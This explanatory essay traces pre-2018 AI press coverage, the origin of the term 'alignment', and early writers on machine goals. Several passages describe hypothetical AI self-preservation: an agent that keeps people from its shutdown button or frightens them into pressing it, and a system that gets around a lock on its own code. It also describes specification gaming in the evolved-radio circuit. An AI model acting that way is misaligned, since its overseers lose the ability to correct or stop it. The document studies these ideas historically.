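# Why public debate about AI before 2018 was about technology and economics rather than alignment with human values

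## AI in public debate before 2018: terms and timeline

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with machines that do tasks people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, recognising a face or translating a letter. In the three decades before 2018, most public debate about AI was about what the machines could do, which companies were building them, and how they would affect growth and jobs. A much smaller group of researchers and writers asked whether such machines would pursue what people value once they became powerful, which researchers now call the alignment problem.

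### What alignment means

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend it to pursue. A small case from 2002 shows why this is hard. Two researchers, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. A genetic algorithm is a program that generates many designs, scores each, keeps the best, varies them and repeats the process. One of the winning designs was a radio. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the circuit used the tracks on its own board as an aerial and picked up oscillating signals from nearby personal computers. The researchers got the signal they had asked for, but they had wanted a circuit that generated its own.

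Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, described the general problem in a November 2014 comment, which the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, reprinted. If a system's objective covers only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective constrains them. A car with the sole objective of arriving early would sacrifice its passengers' comfort and pedestrians' safety. Russell compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The problem can arise with any machine that is good at making decisions, even if it is not conscious or malicious.

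Designers can switch off an oscillator and write a better score. Soares and colleagues asked what happens when a system is capable enough to influence whether it gets switched off. Their model is an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) with a shutdown button. The designers score the agent on its ordinary task while the button is unpressed, and on shutting down once somebody presses it. If shutting down scores lower than the task, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores higher, the agent gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by frightening them. In the simplest version, equal scores remove both incentives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the paper's four authors, later pointed out that the scores do not stay equal. Each setback in the task lowers the score the agent can expect from it, so the agent again gains by getting the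 button pressed. They made this point in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who use the word "alignment" differ in how much of it they want. In a 2018 podcast interview, published as MIRI's *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, Yudkowsky distinguished a narrow conception, in which a system cures Alzheimer's disease without wrecking the rest of the world, from an ambitious one, in which it does the right thing on the largest scale. The definition above covers both.

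### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Yudkowsky gave this problem a label in 2001, when he began writing about "friendly AI", meaning advanced systems that benefit people and do not harm them. His employer, a California non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the phrase for more than a decade. It did not work very well with outsiders. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log (2025) recalled that it confused people because its technical sense was some way from its plain one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred "the control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares disliked talk of "control" because to them it suggested building a machine that wants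 bad things and then forcing it to behave.

The term "value alignment" is older than most accounts of its origin suggest. The contents list of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, the papers of a 2002 symposium held by the main American association for AI research, includes "User-Agent Value Alignment". *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) starts from the economic problem of how to get a delegate with different values to serve the aims of the person who delegated the task. It treats the user as that person and a technological artefact as the delegate, which is recognisably the later subject of value alignment. The paper got little notice, and a commenter in the online forum thread *Resolved: Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"?* found only 18 citations of it and could not tell whether Russell had known of it.

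The word "alignment" took hold in 2014, and the people involved disagree about how. Yudkowsky and Soares credit *Corrigibility* with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". The dates partly support them, since MIRI announced the paper on 18 October 2014 in *New paper: "Corrigibility"*, some weeks before Russell's comment appeared. But the phrase is not in the abstract or introduction of the version that the workshop published in 2015. The introduction does use the adjective, describing the desired system as "in a deep sense aligned with its programmers' motivations".

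Rob Bensinger of MIRI remembered it differently. In another forum thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, he recalled that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. He also checked the drafts of MIRI's research agenda, which still used "Friendly AI" as the name of the goal on 23 October, five days after the *Corrigibility* announcement, but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's comment, which included the phrase "value alignment problem", came out between those dates or very close to the second. In the 2018 interview, Yudkowsky told MIRI's readers that he used "AI alignment" "following Stuart Russell", which is hard to reconcile with the later claim for *Corrigibility*.

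However, a commenter in the same thread as Bensinger reported asking Russell at a public event whether he had coined the name, and said Russell denied it. That account is second-hand, and most of the other testimony relies on memory. The dated texts suggest that a few people were using "aligned" in the autumn of 2014, that Russell used "value alignment" in writing for general readers that November, and that MIRI made "AI alignment" the name of a field. None of them was the first to put the words "value" and "alignment" together.

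MIRI dropped "value" because, as Bensinger explained, learning human values is only part of the problem, and "value alignment" can also sound as if people and machines each had values that must be reconciled. Russell kept using "value alignment" for a while. In 2016, he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues formally defined the value alignment problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is and has to find out by watching and interacting with the human.

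The commenter in *Resolved* said "alignment" began to be widely used in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum put the word in their names, in April and July respectively. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

Anyone who searches older texts for "alignment" will therefore miss most of the discussion. Before late 2014 the same worry was called "friendly AI", "machine ethics" (the study of how to build moral reasoning or moral limits into machines) or "the control problem", or had no label at all. In November 2014 John Brockman, the editor of the website Edge, introduced a debate on AI with a question from Bostrom's book, whether artificial agents will save or destroy us. A search for "alignment" would miss that introduction, though it addresses the same worry.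 The search would also return irrelevant results, since car mechanics align wheels, players of Dungeons & Dragons give their characters an alignment, and sociologists use the word for bringing conduct into accord with what is culturally normal. A contributor to Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* thought the sociologists' sense matched the AI one exactly, but found no sign that Yudkowsky had taken it from them.

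A count of the term "AI alignment" could also overstate the growth of interest in the problem. It would rise steeply between 2014 and 2020 even if interest had stayed the same, because people were renaming the problem.

### Topics, frames and agendas

A text's frame is the angle from which the writer presents its topic. Most researchers use the definition that Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, gave in his 1993 article *Framing*. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, in order to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, a remedy, or a combination of these.

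The Edge debate of 2014 shows the difference. It opened with *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded to warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Lanier's concern was economic. He said that automatic translation depends on fresh examples taken every day from millions of human translators, and that the companies taking them do not pay. He blamed a mythology in which people talk about the software as if it were an independent creature, and so lose sight of the people whose work it runs on. He compared the owners of the big computers to a priesthood living off other people's offerings. His argument implies that the companies should pay the contributors.

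Russell's comment in the same debate was about a machine that pursues the wrong objective. He explained the cause in another piece for Edge a couple of months later. AI researchers had treated the objective as given from outside, so when a system did something stupid, they could call its decisions excellent and blame the objective. He wrote that nobody would accept that excuse from a person. He proposed changing the field's aim from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

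Both texts are about the dangers of AI, but only Russell's frames them as a problem of alignment. The distinction between topic and frame matters for old newspapers, where an article can mention danger, ethics or even extinction and still present AI as a story about products and jobs. Technological and economic framing means presenting AI mainly through its capabilities, products, companies, growth and jobs.

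Agenda setting is a different kind of influence, the effect that media and institutions have on which issues people think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in 1972. They had interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the issues those voters called important with the issues their newspapers and broadcasters stressed. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. The match alone cannot show whether the media influenced voters or voters influenced the media, since editors also try to guess what readers care about. Experiments helped answer that question. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder reported that, over a week of doctored television news, viewers who got extra stories about weak defences came to rank defence higher among the country's problems.

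Agenda setting affects whether people think about AI at all, while framing affects what they think it is about. A single newspaper article can both draw more attention to AI and lead more readers to see it as a question of jobs.

### What counts as public discourse

Public discourse here means news, popular books, official reports, open letters and polls. It excludes technical papers and specialist forums, which are good evidence of who was asking about machine values but poor evidence of what the public heard. *Corrigibility*, for example, was a workshop paper full of utility functions and was unlikely to reach many general readers.

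The boundary of public debate is not always clear. Anyone could read Edge online, but its contributors were mostly scientists and authors. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) reports that nearly 200 public intellectuals sent essays when Edge asked in January 2015 what people thought about machines that think. This was public debate of a sort, but only a narrow slice of the public took part. Polls reach ordinary people, but respondents can answer only the questions that pollsters think are worth asking.

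### Timeline, 1987 to 2017

- 1987: The market for Lisp machines, computers built specially to run AI programs, collapses. A slump in press coverage of AI follows.
- May 1997: IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.
- April 2000: *Wired* publishes "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems.
- 2001: Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*.
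- February 2011: IBM's question-answering system Watson beats two former champions on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*.
- September 2012: A deep neural network from the University of Toronto wins the ImageNet contest in image recognition, with an error rate of about 15 per cent against 26 for the runner-up. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers on large amounts of data, spreads quickly afterwards.
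- January 2014: Google buys the London AI company DeepMind.
- July 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain. The title refers to a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.
- November 2014: *The New York Times* runs John Markoff's article on weapons that choose their own targets on its front page. Edge publishes Lanier's talk and Russell's comment.
- January 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an open letter on research priorities for AI.
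- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI.
- March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul.
- October 2016: The White House publishes *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A companion report on automation and the economy follows in December.
- January 2017: Researchers and executives meeting at Asilomar, California, draw up a list of principles for AI, one of them on value alignment.
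- May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, by three games to none.
- July 2017: China's State Council publishes a national plan for AI development.
- December 2017: DeepMind presents AlphaZero, which learns chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and beats a leading program in each.

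## What newspapers wrote about AI from 1986 to 2018

Several groups of researchers have studied newspaper coverage of AI using content analysis, in which people or software label a sample of texts by fixed categories and count the labels. The counts broadly confirm that American newspapers treated AI as a technology and business story. They are much less reliable for alignment, because newspapers very rarely covered it.

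### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covered the longest period in detail. Fast and Horvitz collected the more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated how closely each paragraph related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked particular hopes and concerns, such as better healthcare or lost jobs.

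Optimistic articles were two to three times as common as pessimistic ones over the thirty years Fast and Horvitz studied. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, and optimistic articles remained more common, but the concerns raised in the pessimistic ones changed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, overstates these findings when it describes the same data as a move from largely optimistic coverage to more critical and ethical reporting.

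The *Times* also tags its articles with subject keywords, and Fast and Horvitz identified the ones most closely tied to AI in each period. Space weapons were among them in the late 1980s, because reporters connected AI with President Reagan's missile defence programme. Chess appeared in the late 1990s, vacuum cleaners and the Segway scooter in the early 2000s, search engines after 2005, and driverless vehicles and start-ups after 2010. Most of the keywords refer to products and projects. "Doomsday" appears in the last period, but a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify.

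The newspaper's coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz said the cause of the rise was unclear, but noted that it followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar on the long-term future of AI. That meeting took place about eight years before the Asilomar meeting that produced the 2017 principles. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the earlier meeting, so he was well placed to know about its effect but not a neutral judge of it.

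The fear that AI would take jobs rose sharply in the last years of the sample, while the hope that it would make work easier became less common. Complaints that the field was making too little progress peaked in 1988. The share of AI articles that mentioned "loss of control", the category nearest to alignment, more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, but there were only 231 recorded mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year.

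Even 231 is probably too many, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a concern if just one of the three workers said it did. The workers often disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz tried requiring one, two or three votes for one concern, military uses of AI, and checked for themselves every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. With one vote, 81 per cent of the paragraphs expressed the concern. With two, all of them did, but 41 per cent of the genuine paragraphs were lost. Requiring all three votes lost 82 per cent. They settled on one vote because many of the categories had so few paragraphs.

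This rule inflates the counts for rare categories much more than for common ones, because false ticks come from the large pool of paragraphs that do not express the concern. If each of three workers wrongly ticks a box once in 200 such paragraphs, about 1.5 per cent of those paragraphs will get at least one false tick. If 2,000 of 8,000 paragraphs express a common hope, the other 6,000 add about 90 false positives, and the total is less than 5 per cent too high. If only 50 paragraphs express a rare fear, the other 7,950 add about 119 false positives, and the total is more than three times the true number.

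These error rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for loss of control. If mentions of loss of control were genuine as often as mentions of military uses, about 187 of the 231 would be genuine. The real number is probably lower, since a robot soldier is easier to recognise than a loss of control. The rising trend is more reliable than the total. If workers wrongly ticked the category at the same rate in every decade, their errors would have added the same amount to the early and late shares, making growth look smaller than it was. The bigger problem with the trend is that it starts from very few articles.

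To check whether the trend held outside the *Times*, Fast and Horvitz trained software on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. Mentions of losing control rose there too, which suggests that the rise did not just reflect the choices of the *Times*'s editors, although the software was trained on the same loose labels.

### Five American newspapers, 2009 to 2018

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched *USA Today*, *The New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and *The Washington Post* for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018. They drew a random sample of 399 articles, in proportion to how much each paper had published each year. Three graduate students recorded each article's main topic, any other topics, and whether it discussed risks, benefits,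 both or neither.

The table gives their counts, with the four smallest groups (science fiction, education, entertainment and "other") added together.

| Main topic | Risks only | Benefits only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 15 | 51 | 31 | 46 | 143 |
| Science and technology | 23 | 24 | 29 | 20 | 96 |
| Politics and policy | 16 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 49 |
| Threats | 13 | 0 | 17 | 4 | 34 |
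| Ethics | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| All others | 10 | 12 | 8 | 22 | 52 |
| Total | 89 | 96 | 99 | 115 | 399 |

Business was the main topic of 143 of the 399 articles, or 36 per cent, and science and technology of another 96. Together they account for 60 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for threats and ethics combined. The gap widens when minor topics are included, since business came up in 264 articles.

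Business articles were also unusually positive about AI. If topic had made no difference to how articles treated risk, about 34 of the 143 business articles would have discussed only benefits and about 32 only risks. The students found 51 and 15. Of the other 256 articles, 74 discussed only risks and 45 only benefits, so the slight lead of benefits in the whole sample came entirely from business coverage. Articles about AI and politics were more than twice as likely to discuss only risks as only benefits.

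The two studies differ on how positive the coverage was. Fast and Horvitz found that optimism outweighed pessimism by two or three to one, while in the table above, almost as many of the articles sampled by Chuan and colleagues discuss at least one risk (188) as at least one benefit (195). The studies used different measures, and an article can discuss a risk and still be optimistic. A quarter of the articles in Chuan and colleagues' sample discussed both risks and benefits. Their sample is also much more recent. Their yearly percentages imply that 332 of the 399 articles appeared in 2016 or later.

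The sample includes very few articles from the years before that. The same percentages imply four articles for 2009, six each for 2010 and 2011, nine for 2012, eight for 2013 and ten for 2014. Chuan and colleagues report that business became the leading topic in 2012, but it was the topic of only three of that year's nine articles. Their figures for individual years before 2016 are based on so few articles that they show almost nothing.

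The sample includes 142 articles from 2018. Business was the main topic of 30 per cent of these, against about 39 per cent of the earlier ones, so the totals for the whole sample slightly understate how far business dominated before 2018. The share of articles that mentioned ethics rose from 8.1 per cent in 2017 (roughly 10 of 123) to 26.8 per cent in 2018 (roughly 38 of 142), which is too large an increase to put down to chance in the sampling. However, the ethics category was broad. One of the articles with ethics as its main topic was about using AI against the wildlife trade, and most articles that raised ethical questions made a general mention of privacy or misuse in a headline or closing paragraph and did not discuss it further.

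Chuan and colleagues say their search found 2,485 articles, but their figures for the five newspapers sum to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals the figure for the *Los Angeles Times*, so they probably counted that newspaper twice. They also report 211 articles with benefits and 190 with risks in the text, but 195 and 188 in the table. Business still ranks first despite these errors, but they make it unwise to rely on the margin between benefits and risks.

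A more serious problem is that *The New York Times* supplied 1,475 of those 2,211 articles, or two thirds, and the researchers sampled from each newspaper in proportion to its number of articles. For 2009 to 2016, their study and the one by Fast and Horvitz therefore draw largely on the same newspaper. The *Wall Street Journal*, which neither study covered, provides some separate evidence. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), the share of the *Journal*'s articles about the risks of AI stayed low until 2016. That share covers risks of every kind, including risks to investors.

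### The complaint that coverage was hostile

Many people who worked on AI in these years did not think the press was on their side. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that computer scientists and technologists in the private sector complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and too focused on "killer robots". The article also says that Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had called coverage of AI "sensationalised crap".

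In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the complaint that news coverage of AI was negative. They called the belief behind it the "Terminator Syndrome", less because of the film than because they thought the belief could end public discussion of AI before it began. They used a Google sentiment analysis program to score how positive or negative the language was in news coverage from 1956 to 2018, and the results did not support the complaint.

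The first thirty years of that span probably contributed little, because Fast and Horvitz found only 40 abstracts of *Times* articles from 1956 to 1986 that mentioned AI, the first of them from 1977. A sentiment score is also a crude measure here. Fast and Horvitz deliberately avoided it because the emotional tone of a text is different from its view of the future. For example, a cheerful profile of someone who expects AI to end the world might score as positive.

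Still, three different methods gave similar results. Neither the paid workers, the graduate students nor Google's software found the press hostile to AI. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines in popular American outlets grew steadily more negative from 2000 to 2019, so AI was getting favourable treatment even as the news in general became gloomier.

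Most studies of newspaper coverage from this period draw heavily on the *Times*, *The Washington Post* or both, so they may understate newspapers' enthusiasm for AI. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) lists both papers as liberal-leaning. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* compared 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning American outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, partly because they were more concerned that it would magnify social biases. Those articles date from May 2019 to May 2021, however, and nobody has shown that the same divide existed before 2018.

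None of this refutes Lipton's complaint about sensationalism. Newspapers can be as sensational about a cure for cancer as about a robot uprising, so counting positive articles doesn't show how much of the coverage was good reporting and how much was hype.

### Jobs, laboratories and science fiction

Other studies ranked the subjects of AI coverage differently, mostly because they searched for different words in different publications.

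*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) covers 10,089 articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published between 1985 and 2020. The researchers used topic modelling, in which software groups articles by the words that tend to occur together and researchers name each group. Of the ten topics, "Work" was the most prominent over time, peaking in 2016 with 383 articles. This supports the view that the debate was about economics, but the researchers had searched for "automation" as well as "artificial intelligence", and an article about automation is very likely to be about jobs.

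The researchers also read every tenth article themselves and placed the frames they found on a scale from utopian to dystopian. The most common were "Helping hand", in which AI assists people with a task, "Shortcoming", in which it falls short, and "Conflict", in which people accept it reluctantly or fight over it. The researchers could not identify a frame in another 76 articles, most of which were plain economic updates from companies. Such updates may also explain why Chuan and colleagues found 46 business articles that discussed neither risks nor benefits. Much AI coverage seems to have reported only what a company had done.

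Cools and colleagues say their results on tone agree with those of Fast and Horvitz, since the utopian frames outnumbered the "Frankenstein's monster" and "Shortcoming" frames over the whole period. But they also report that coverage was more dystopian from 1985 to the end of the 1990s and became more utopian after that, whereas Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout. Part of the difference may come from the "Shortcoming" frame, which counts an article about a useless translation program as dystopian. Articles like that were common when AI was falling short of what was promised, and they are pessimistic about the technology without expressing fear of it.

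*The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) provides the main evidence against the simple view that economics dominated coverage of AI. Nguyen and Hekman used software to sort 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and two technology publications, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, into 14 groups by vocabulary. They then combined the groups into four themes: society and culture (921 articles), research and science (844), economics (704) and politics (629). The largest group, "Robots in Culture", had 691 articles, and its typical words include "fiction", "novel", "story" and "show".

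Nguyen and Hekman's sample runs from 2010 to May 2021, and *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* supply 85 per cent of it, so it is a poor guide to the American newspapers that the other researchers studied. But it suggests that many readers came across AI in arts coverage. They report that the outlets covered AI mainly as a research subject or a cultural idea until about 2013 or 2014, when articles about practical uses began to spread across many fields. Articles about governing AI increased later, from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and the coverage grew more critical over the decade.

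*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, is a small study of coverage by three major newspapers and one cable news network. Most of the stories were positive. The two most common frames were social progress and "Pandora's box", the story of a scientific creation that escapes its makers. If this is right, audiences were quite familiar with the idea of runaway AI by 2018. But Chuan and colleagues found that newspapers gave specific details when they wrote about lost jobs, privacy or misuse, and few when they wrote about a threat to human existence or a technology running out of control.

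Evidence from outside the United States and Britain is scarcer. Vergeer (2020) examined every newspaper in the Netherlands from 2000 to 2018 and found that AI coverage grew from 2014 onward, across a wide range of topics. Football-playing robots appeared throughout the period. *Tracing the evolution of AI* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2020) found that news media mainly presented AI as something imaginary, a commercial product or a field of research, and that negative reports dealt with various ethical issues.

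These results are more consistent than the rankings suggest. Technology was prominent in every sample. Business was the leading topic in the general American newspapers, especially from 2016, while culture and research led in a sample with many technology writers. "Technological and economic" is a fair description of the coverage as a whole, as long as it allows for a large amount of science fiction.

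### Why the counts do not measure alignment

None of these researchers had a category for alignment, so Stuart Russell's comment of November 2014, about machines that pursue the wrong objective, would not have fitted neatly into any of their schemes. A worker using Fast and Horvitz's scheme would probably have ticked "loss of control", whose examples were Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. The worker might also have ticked "absence of appropriate ethics". Chuan and colleagues would have had to choose between "threat", "ethics" and "science and technology". Cools and colleagues might have put it under "Frankenstein's monster", along with articles about machines taking people's jobs, which they also counted as a loss of human control. Their "Ethics" frame appeared mostly in articles about autonomous weapons. Nguyen and Hekman searched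 for four kinds of risk (biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation), and Russell's argument involves none of them.

A rise in "loss of control" or "ethics" need not mean that newspapers were paying more attention to alignment, but the categories do give a rough upper limit on how much they covered it. Most articles mainly about alignment would have fallen under threats or ethics. Those two topics account for 59 of the 399 articles, and many of the 59 were about something else. Some articles about alignment could have fallen under science and technology, and articles on any topic could have mentioned it in passing. Even so, alignment can only have been a small part of what these newspapers printed about AI.

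The studies are hard to compare more exactly because each team drew up its own list of frames. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes four broad categories for future researchers to share, so that they can compare results while still finding frames for themselves. Researchers also call different things framing. A group of articles with similar vocabulary is closer to a topic than to a frame in Entman's sense, since it does not show what the writer thought the problem was or who should fix it. The samples also leave out almost all television and most of the world's newspapers. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) notes that researchers have concentrated on Western outlets, particularly American and British ones.

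The counts are weakest as evidence of what caused the coverage. Chuan and colleagues found that 258 of their 399 articles cited someone from a company, while 116 cited a scientist. This could have happened because companies decided what the public heard about AI, or because editors had decided to cover AI as business and sent their reporters to ask companies about it. The Chapel Hill study of voters and newspapers left a similar question about causes open.

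Newspapers may also have written little about alignment because they need events to report. Chuan and colleagues classed 61 per cent of the articles as episodic, meaning that they centred on a particular event or example, such as a press conference for a new product. Before 2018, companies could offer newspapers a launch, an acquisition or a chess match almost every week, while researchers worried about the goals of machines that did not yet exist could offer very little news.

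## Who asked about machine values before 2018

Researchers had been publishing their worries about the goals of future machines since 1960, but they rarely had news to offer. They wrote mostly for scientists, philosophers and a few online communities until 2014, when several celebrities took up the subject.

### Wiener, Good and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener warned about the purposes people put into machines in a lecture at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that they can therefore always step in and change what it is doing.

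Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It chose moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces it had captured, and it adjusted the weights based on which past games had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Machines are also fast, so a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did it, and by then it is too late to object.

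A machine given a slightly wrong purpose will pursue it to the end if nobody can intervene in time. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. His more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

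This is recognisably the alignment problem, and it can arise even if the machine does not rebel, since the bottle factory and the war machine both do exactly what their owners told them to do. Wiener also wrote about domination. He compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient, and thought that nobody could be completely both. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes from that passage and takes Wiener to mean that capable machines may question human control and try to reverse it.

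Wiener could have reached a much larger audience ten years earlier. *The New York Times* invited him to write about the machine age in 1949, but the essay, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), stayed unpublished in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until an independent scholar found it in December 2012. His last book on the subject, *God & Golem, Inc.*, came out in the final year of his life and, according to The Marginalian (2019), won a posthumous National Book Award.

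I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes, added the idea that machines might improve themselves. He told an audience at IBM in 1959 that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) wrote that machines, "properly 'motivated'", could even give useful political and economic advice. He thought they would need to, because they would eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and design cheap robots, which would cause unemployment.

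The version people remember is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

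According to Gizmodo, discussions of AI and the singularity, the point at which machines overtake people, rarely leave this argument out. But it was a small part of Good's paper. His section on the value of ultraintelligent machines takes up about four of more than fifty pages, and most of the others are about memory, meaning and how to build such a machine. He opened the paper by saying that "the survival of man" depended on building one early. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) reports that in 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

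Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a different objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that people should not let computers make certain decisions, including those of a judge or a therapist, even if computers could make them competently. He thought these decisions required an understanding that comes only from living a human life. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. His secretary had watched him write it, but she still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, and some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs.

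Wiener's problem would go away if people could state their purposes perfectly. Weizenbaum's would not, because he objected to the delegation itself.

### Machine ethics and friendly AI

In the 2000s a group of philosophers and computer scientists tried to build moral judgement into machines, which Weizenbaum had warned against. The best-known book on machine ethics is *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. They argued that engineers were already building systems whose choices affected people, so the systems would need some sensitivity to moral considerations. Programmers could work from the top down by writing in a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or a list of duties, or from the bottom up by letting the machine learn, roughly as a child does. Rules are hard to apply to situations nobody foresaw, and a machine that learns from examples can learn the wrong lesson.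 Wallach and Allen expected designers would have to combine the two approaches.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a small working program that advised on whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. They gave it cases on which ethicists agreed, and scored each option by how far it would harm the patient, benefit the patient and respect the patient's autonomy. The program derived a rule from these cases: a doctor or nurse should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or forgo a great deal of benefit. The Andersons described their work to a general audience in *Scientific American* in October 2010.

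The Andersons could correct their program whenever its rule turned out badly, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and the other friendly-AI writers had a very different machine in mind. Yudkowsky worried about a system that could redesign itself, surpass its makers and keep whatever goals it had at that point. He distrusted any list of duties because it would be bound to leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested having the system work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed.

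Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote this at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed MIRI, which he had co-founded in 2000. At first he had wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He found most of his readers online, through the community blog LessWrong, which he started in 2009, and a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. The institute also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006, but the public face of the singularity was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was looking forward to it. *Time* put the subject on its cover in February 2011 with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal".

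### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Yudkowsky's worry needed an explanation of why a machine with a harmless goal would do harm. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave one in a ten-minute talk in Memphis in March 2008. His example in the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however people built the system.

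A game-playing system has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps it in every game it will ever play. It also has a reason to be careful, since even a slight change to its goal would do lasting damage, judged by its current goal. It therefore needs a clear record of what its goal is. Omohundro did not think designers could prevent self-improvement by locking the system out of its own code. If changing the code would serve its goal, a capable system would look for a way around the lock, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work.

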